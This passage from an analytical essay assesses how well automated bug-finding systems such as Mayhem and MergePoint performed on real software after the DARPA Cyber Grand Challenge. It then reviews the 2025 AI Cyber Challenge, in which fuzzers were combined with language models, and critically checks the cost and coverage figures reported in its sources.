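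The auditors also concluded that the code they had assessed was "highly unlikely" to contain such flaws. A vulnerability catalogued later, CVE-2018-25032, can corrupt memory in zlib's compression code in versions before 1.2.12, including 1.2.8, the version audited. The functions they tested may not have been able to trigger that bug, but their clean result did not show that the library as a whole was safe.

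The coverage figures are more informative. Line coverage is the share of a file's lines that the test inputs caused to run, and branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes at its decision points. These are six of the fifteen files:

| File | What it does | Line coverage | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| inftrees.c | builds decoding tables | 98.3% | 93.7% |
| trees.c | builds encoding tables | 93.6% | 89.4% |
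| inflate.c | decompresses data | 75.3% | 65.9% |
| deflate.c | compresses data | 44.0% | 30.7% |
| crc32.c | computes checksums | 29.1% | 32.6% |
| infback.c | decompresses by another method | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The code that builds these tables had contained flaws before, so high coverage there was welcome. zlib's own handwritten tests cover inftrees.c, infback.c and inffast.c completely and inflate.c almost completely, but they run almost nothing else. Cyberdyne reached a much wider range of files, starting from very few sample inputs. That is a success on real code, though running a line once does not test every value that might make it fail.

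The zero occurred because nothing in the test setup called the functions in infback.c, and Cyberdyne could not call them by itself. A contest program starts at one place and reads what its client sends, but a library's functions run only when another program calls them. Somebody therefore has to write harnesses, small programs that feed test inputs to the chosen functions.

Writing a harness requires understanding the library. For example, zlib's gzread function reads from a compressed file that gzopen must already have opened. A harness that calls gzread without that step might cause a crash, but only by misusing the library. Such rules aren't in the machine code, so the writer has to find them in the documentation, which may omit some. The writer must also decide how long an input may be and what any configuration files should contain.

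A program that just reads a file needs only a trivial harness. A library may need many carefully written ones, though engineers can start with one and add others during the audit. Goodman and Dinaburg acknowledge that the automation generated inputs and found bugs, but people still had to convert the software and write the harnesses. The CGC machines never needed that help because the challenge writers had given every program the same simple way to receive input.

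## What Mayhem and later systems did on real software

Mayhem was exploiting ordinary Linux programs four years before it won the Cyber Grand Challenge, so its basic methods did not depend on DECREE. That earlier success also makes it hard to tell how much the contest helped Mayhem find flaws afterwards.

### Twenty-nine exploits in 2012

Cha and colleagues tried the first version of Mayhem on 22 Linux programs and seven Windows programs. It produced an exploit for every program, using only the binaries. Each exploit opened a shell, a command prompt from which an attacker can run other programs. The quickest exploit took two seconds to produce and the slowest almost four hours.

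The researchers had deliberately picked vulnerable programs, so the perfect record is weak evidence of how Mayhem would do on a program chosen at random. Only two of the flaws were new. For ten of the programs, the researchers also gave Mayhem an input known to cause a crash, so it only had to turn the crash into an exploit. For six programs, they later gave it shorter and shorter pieces of such inputs. In most cases, removing a single character could be enough to stop Mayhem from finding the flaw within the time limit. The exploits were also not designed to bypass two standard defences of modern operating systems, which shuffle a program's memory layout and stop it from running data as instructions.

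By 2012, Mayhem had models of about 30 Linux system calls and could take its input from a network connection. Building these features was some of the tedious work that contestants later didn't have to do on DECREE. Mayhem still could not handle threads that interact, which is a harder problem.

### Every program in Debian

Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues (2014) later ran a much broader test in *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting*. They ran MergePoint, an extended version of Mayhem, on 33,248 programs from Debian, a free version of Linux. They used every program they could extract from Debian's main collection, so they could not favour easy targets.

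MergePoint's main addition was veritesting, which limits the doubling of paths at every branch. One example program counts the letter B in a 100-character input and fails if it finds exactly 75. Ordinary symbolic execution splits in two at each character, which makes 2¹⁰⁰ paths. Veritesting puts both outcomes of each check into one formula: the counter rises by one if the character is B and otherwise stays the same. It then solves the formula for a total of 75. Veritesting found the bug in 47 seconds, while the original Mayhem and three other symbolic executors all failed to find it in an hour.

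On 1,023 ordinary Linux programs, MergePoint found 148 bugs with veritesting and 76 without it. The dispute over the contest mostly lacks controlled comparisons like this, though this one compares two forms of symbolic execution and omits fuzzing.

Brumley later gave larger totals for the Debian work:

| | 2014 paper | Brumley's 2018 article |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 33,248 | 37,391 |
| Distinct bugs | 11,687 | 13,875 |
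| Exploits that open a shell | 152 | 250 |
| Computing time | 18 CPU-months | 3 CPU-years |
| Time per program | under 15 minutes per run | 5 minutes |
| Cost per bug | $0.28 | $0.28 |
| Cost per exploit | – | $21 |

Brumley's run times contradict each other, because three years of computing spread over 37,391 programs is about 42 minutes each, rather than five. The original paper is also inconsistent, as its results table gives a run time of 235,623,757 seconds, or about 7.5 years, instead of 18 months. The researchers ran each program up to three times, for less than 15 minutes each time, which allows at most about 2.3 years, so 18 months is plausible but 7.5 years is not, unless the table includes other experiments.

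The prices are doubtful too. Avgerinos and colleagues used a private cluster and calculated that the work would have cost 28 cents per bug on computers rented from Amazon. At that price, their 11,687 bugs would have cost about $3,270, or $21.50 for each of the 152 exploits. The same calculation with Brumley's totals gives less than $16 per exploit. His $21 probably comes from the smaller study, and it covers only computing, not the time people spent reporting the bugs.

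Brumley contrasts the $21 with the $145,000 that a hacker won for three exploits against web browsers. The comparison is unfair because many of the Debian programs take input only from the person running them, who can usually open a shell without an exploit. In a reply to security specialists on a public mailing list, Rebert (2013) confirmed that most of the bugs "have no security implications". He thought crashes mattered mainly in programs that run with more privileges than their user, or that open files from untrusted people. Mayhem did not test network connections in this study.

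The bugs were real. Debian's maintainers had fixed 162 of them by the time the paper appeared, and had marked none of the 1,043 reported crashes as unreproducible. But testing at this scale left no time to adapt the set-up to each program. MergePoint gave every program the same short arguments and small files, and in 9,517 programs (29%) it never reached a branch that depended on the input, so it had nothing to explore.

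All this happened before the final. The team says the contest's main contributions were automatic patching, which they had not done before, and the discovery that combining several techniques, including fuzzing, worked better than the best single one. Bugs found later in real software can't show how much these additions helped unless somebody also ran the older Mayhem on the same programs.

### objdump and OpenSSL

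The best-documented test after the contest is Williamson's, described on ForAllSecure's blog. In 2017 he ran Mayhem on objdump, a standard tool that displays the contents of binaries. People had already fuzzed its core library, libbfd, heavily, and reports of new bugs had declined in the preceding months. Williamson reasoned that existing fuzzers had probably found most of the bugs they could, so new ones would suggest that Mayhem could find bugs those fuzzers couldn't.

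He ran Mayhem for about 60 hours in total, on one workstation with an eight-thread processor. Each morning he sorted through the crashes, reported the bugs, added the maintainer's fixes and restarted the test. To avoid counting the same bug twice, he reported only one or two at a time for each file format. His reports led to 12 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Three of the bugs corrupted memory, which might let an attacker run code. Eight could reveal the contents of memory, and one could only crash the program. In one module, Mayhem almost immediately found a bug that people had missed when reporting flaws in the same area a few weeks earlier.

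This is good evidence that Mayhem could find new flaws in well-tested code not written for a contest, but weaker evidence for Williamson's view that fuzzing and symbolic execution work better together. He tested one program, chosen because it looked "ripe" for the approach, and did not run an ordinary fuzzer on the same machine for the same 60 hours. Bug reports can also decline because people have stopped looking. Williamson did the sorting and reporting himself, so the test involved much more human help than the contest allowed.

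Even sooner after the final, Mayhem's makers had found a flaw in OpenSSL, the library that once contained Heartbleed. The advisory that Red Hat reproduces credits Tyler Nighswander with reporting it on 12 October 2016. A malformed message could crash programs that used the library. OpenSSL rated the flaw moderate. It affected only the 1.1.0 series, so it had not gone undetected through years of testing as Heartbleed had.

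### A flaw found by accident

ForAllSecure's most serious public find is a flaw in OpenWrt, a Linux-based operating system used in millions of network routers. The WIRED article reproduced by Packet Storm lists it among the bugs found by Mayhem. Guido Vranken, the researcher who found it, gives a more complicated account of the discovery in ForAllSecure's *Uncovering OpenWRT Remote Code Execution (CVE-2020-7982)*.

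OpenWrt's package manager, opkg, downloads software over an unencrypted connection. To make this safe, it is supposed to reject any package that doesn't match its checksum, a short code calculated from the genuine file. Vranken wanted Mayhem to supply the packages, so he first checked that opkg would accept a download from his own computer. When he gave it a file of random bytes, opkg crashed.

But opkg should have rejected the file without trying to unpack it. Vranken read the code and found that a stray space before the checksum made opkg skip the comparison. Anyone who could intercept the connection could therefore install their own software on the router. The mistake had been there for almost three years. OpenWrt's *Security Advisory 2020-01-31-1* (2020) credits the discovery to Vranken, working for ForAllSecure.

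Mayhem reproduced the crash after a slight change to opkg, but the errors it detected were memory errors in the code that unpacks packages. If that code had handled bad data properly, opkg would have installed the attacker's package without crashing, and Mayhem would have had nothing to detect. A person had to recognise that the missing check was the real problem.

Vranken's wider work on OpenWrt combined custom harnesses, manual inspection and tests on unmodified binaries. He was pleased with how little preparation the binaries needed and set up dozens of OpenWrt programs within weeks. This supports the claim that Mayhem let one expert test a lot more software, but not that it was fully autonomous.

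### From contest machine to product

ForAllSecure spent about eight months after the contest deciding what to do next. CyberScoop's *The tech behind the DARPA Grand Challenge winner will now be used* reports that the Pentagon then gave the company a two-year, seven-figure contract to look for flaws in military systems such as ships and aircraft. Brumley said at the time that the military was largely interested in Mayhem's "self-healing" abilities, and the company expected to support Windows soon.

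By 2020 the product still worked only on Linux programs and was not patching them by itself. In ForAllSecure's *Open Source Security Podcast EP. 151* (2019), Brumley says the company was trying to commercialize some of the contest technology, but "definitely not everything". The company's own accounts and the WIRED article give a fairly clear picture of what it kept:

| Ability shown in the contest | Status in the product by 2020 |
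|---|---|
| Finding flaws and proving them with an input | Included, for compiled programs on Linux |
| Creating regression tests | Included |
| Patching binaries | Held back |
| Deciding when to attack or patch | Not a priority |
| Attacking other machines | Set aside |

Customers mostly wanted help finding flaws and testing software. ForAllSecure's *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense* attributes the delay in patching to legal rather than technical problems, because an owner who lets Mayhem alter a program might break its licence or lose the right to support. Legal problems are probably only part of the explanation, given the Shellphish team's doubts about patching large binaries.

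Brumley also says that from about 2017 the company had to port the contest technology to Linux. This is a little surprising, since Mayhem began on Linux, and it suggests that two years of work on DECREE set back its Linux support. According to a ForAllSecure post, the company also had to build the machinery for loading each customer's program, which DARPA had provided for the contest. Some software was unsuitable for Mayhem altogether. One potential customer told Brumley that it tested its program by putting it on a vehicle and flying it.

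In 2020 the Pentagon made Mayhem available to any military or intelligence organisation through a contract usually reported as worth $45 million, which is the most those organisations could spend, not the amount paid. The contract shows that the military found Mayhem useful, but it doesn't measure how well Mayhem finds flaws.

The WIRED article has more direct evidence. Mayhem found a vulnerability in a passenger aircraft's control software within minutes, and the manufacturer confirmed and fixed it. At the internet company Cloudflare, Mayhem altered sample photos until one crashed the software that resizes images. David Haynes, the engineer who ran this test, says fuzzing tools usually need too much adaptation to each program and that Mayhem needed less. These are individual successes, and the article gives no figures for how often Mayhem found nothing.

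Ruoyu Wang, who had worked on Mechanical Phish, told WIRED in 2020 that automated bug finders could not help much with complex internet services and could not detect when they were stuck and needed human help.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next contest for cyber reasoning systems, the AI Cyber Challenge, dealt with some of these doubts. Its final, in August 2025, used real open-source projects in which the organisers had planted flaws. Mayhem was not among the seven finalists, but new systems from Shellphish and Trail of Bits were.

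Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, report that the systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The projects ranged from 16,000 lines of code to the 4.9 million of Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic, whereas the CGC used small programs. The scoring was also a better measure of ability, because teams earned points for what they submitted and an idle machine would have scored nothing.

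In other ways, the task was easier than in 2016. The systems had source code, could prove a flaw with just a crash, and didn't have to defend themselves against rivals. For 30 of the planted flaws, they were also given the recent code change to examine, which was at most 1,407 lines long.

According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams together found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%), averaging 45 minutes per patch. DARPA has also published higher rates of 86% and 68%, which are consistent with the same 54 and 43 flaws out of 63. Zhang and colleagues count 63 flaws after excluding five challenges that had no harnesses.

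The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Six were in C code and 12 in Java, according to *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, published by ARPA-H, the health research agency that helped to run the contest. It notes that one project's maintainers had found and fixed one of the C flaws in parallel. CyberScoop reports that the teams patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of those in C. Only the six C flaws were in the kind of language Mayhem was built for. Its 2020 product did not support Java, so most of this success was on software that Mayhem could not have tested.

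DARPA puts the average cost of a successful task at about $152, which DARPA official Kathleen Fisher called "super, super cheap" compared with a person's time in an episode of the agency's podcast. But a task could be a proof, a patch, an assessment of a security alert or a bundle of related findings, and several teams could succeed at the same one. The teams spent a total of $359,000 and found 72 planted and real flaws, which works out to about $5,000 per flaw, including the patches. That may still be good value, but the cost per flaw is more useful than the cost per task to somebody deciding whether to pay for such a search.

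People also still had to prepare the software. The organisers took their projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, and these projects came with build tools and harnesses. They did not score the five challenges without harnesses, including one on the kernel, or core, of FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices. The Linux kernel was not on the final's project list. The contest therefore tested whether machines could find flaws in real code once somebody had connected it to a fuzzer, as Trail of Bits' engineers had done for zlib.

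### What language models added

All seven finalists still used fuzzing. Most of them also used language models to write small programs that generated test inputs, either to get the fuzzer started or to get it past a check where it was stuck. In Mayhem, the symbolic executor did this second job. For the toy service from the first section, a language model could infer from the source code that x + 5 has to equal 1,000,000,007 and write a program that outputs the right four bytes. The model might get the arithmetic wrong, which an equation solver would not, but the fuzzer would expose the error when it ran the service on those bytes.

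Language models could also do things that Mayhem couldn't. Five teams had them write proofs directly, usually after picking out suspicious code. If an attempt failed, the fuzzer could still use it as a starting point. Language models can read source code and infer its purpose, so they might notice a mistake like the one in opkg, where a crash is only a side effect. Some of the planted flaws were of this broader kind, such as errors that let an attacker reach forbidden files or run commands. Patches changed the source code, which avoids the problem of moving addresses around in a binary.

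Language models accounted for $82,000 of the $359,000 expense. DARPA's programme manager, Andrew Carney, told Cybersecurity Dive that the teams had used them "alongside traditional dynamic and static analysis techniques". The contest's totals therefore can't be credited to language models alone.

The results strongly support Mayhem's goal of finding and repairing flaws in real software with little human help. They also support Mayhem's pairing of a fast fuzzer with a tool that can reason about the code, though that tool no longer has to be a symbolic executor. Zhang and colleagues list the winner, Team Atlanta, as one of three teams that invested in more advanced fuzzing techniques, including forms of symbolic execution. Trail of Bits, which had paired a fuzzer with a symbolic executor for the CGC, is not on that list. It came second, using mid-priced language models where its traditional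 tools fell short.
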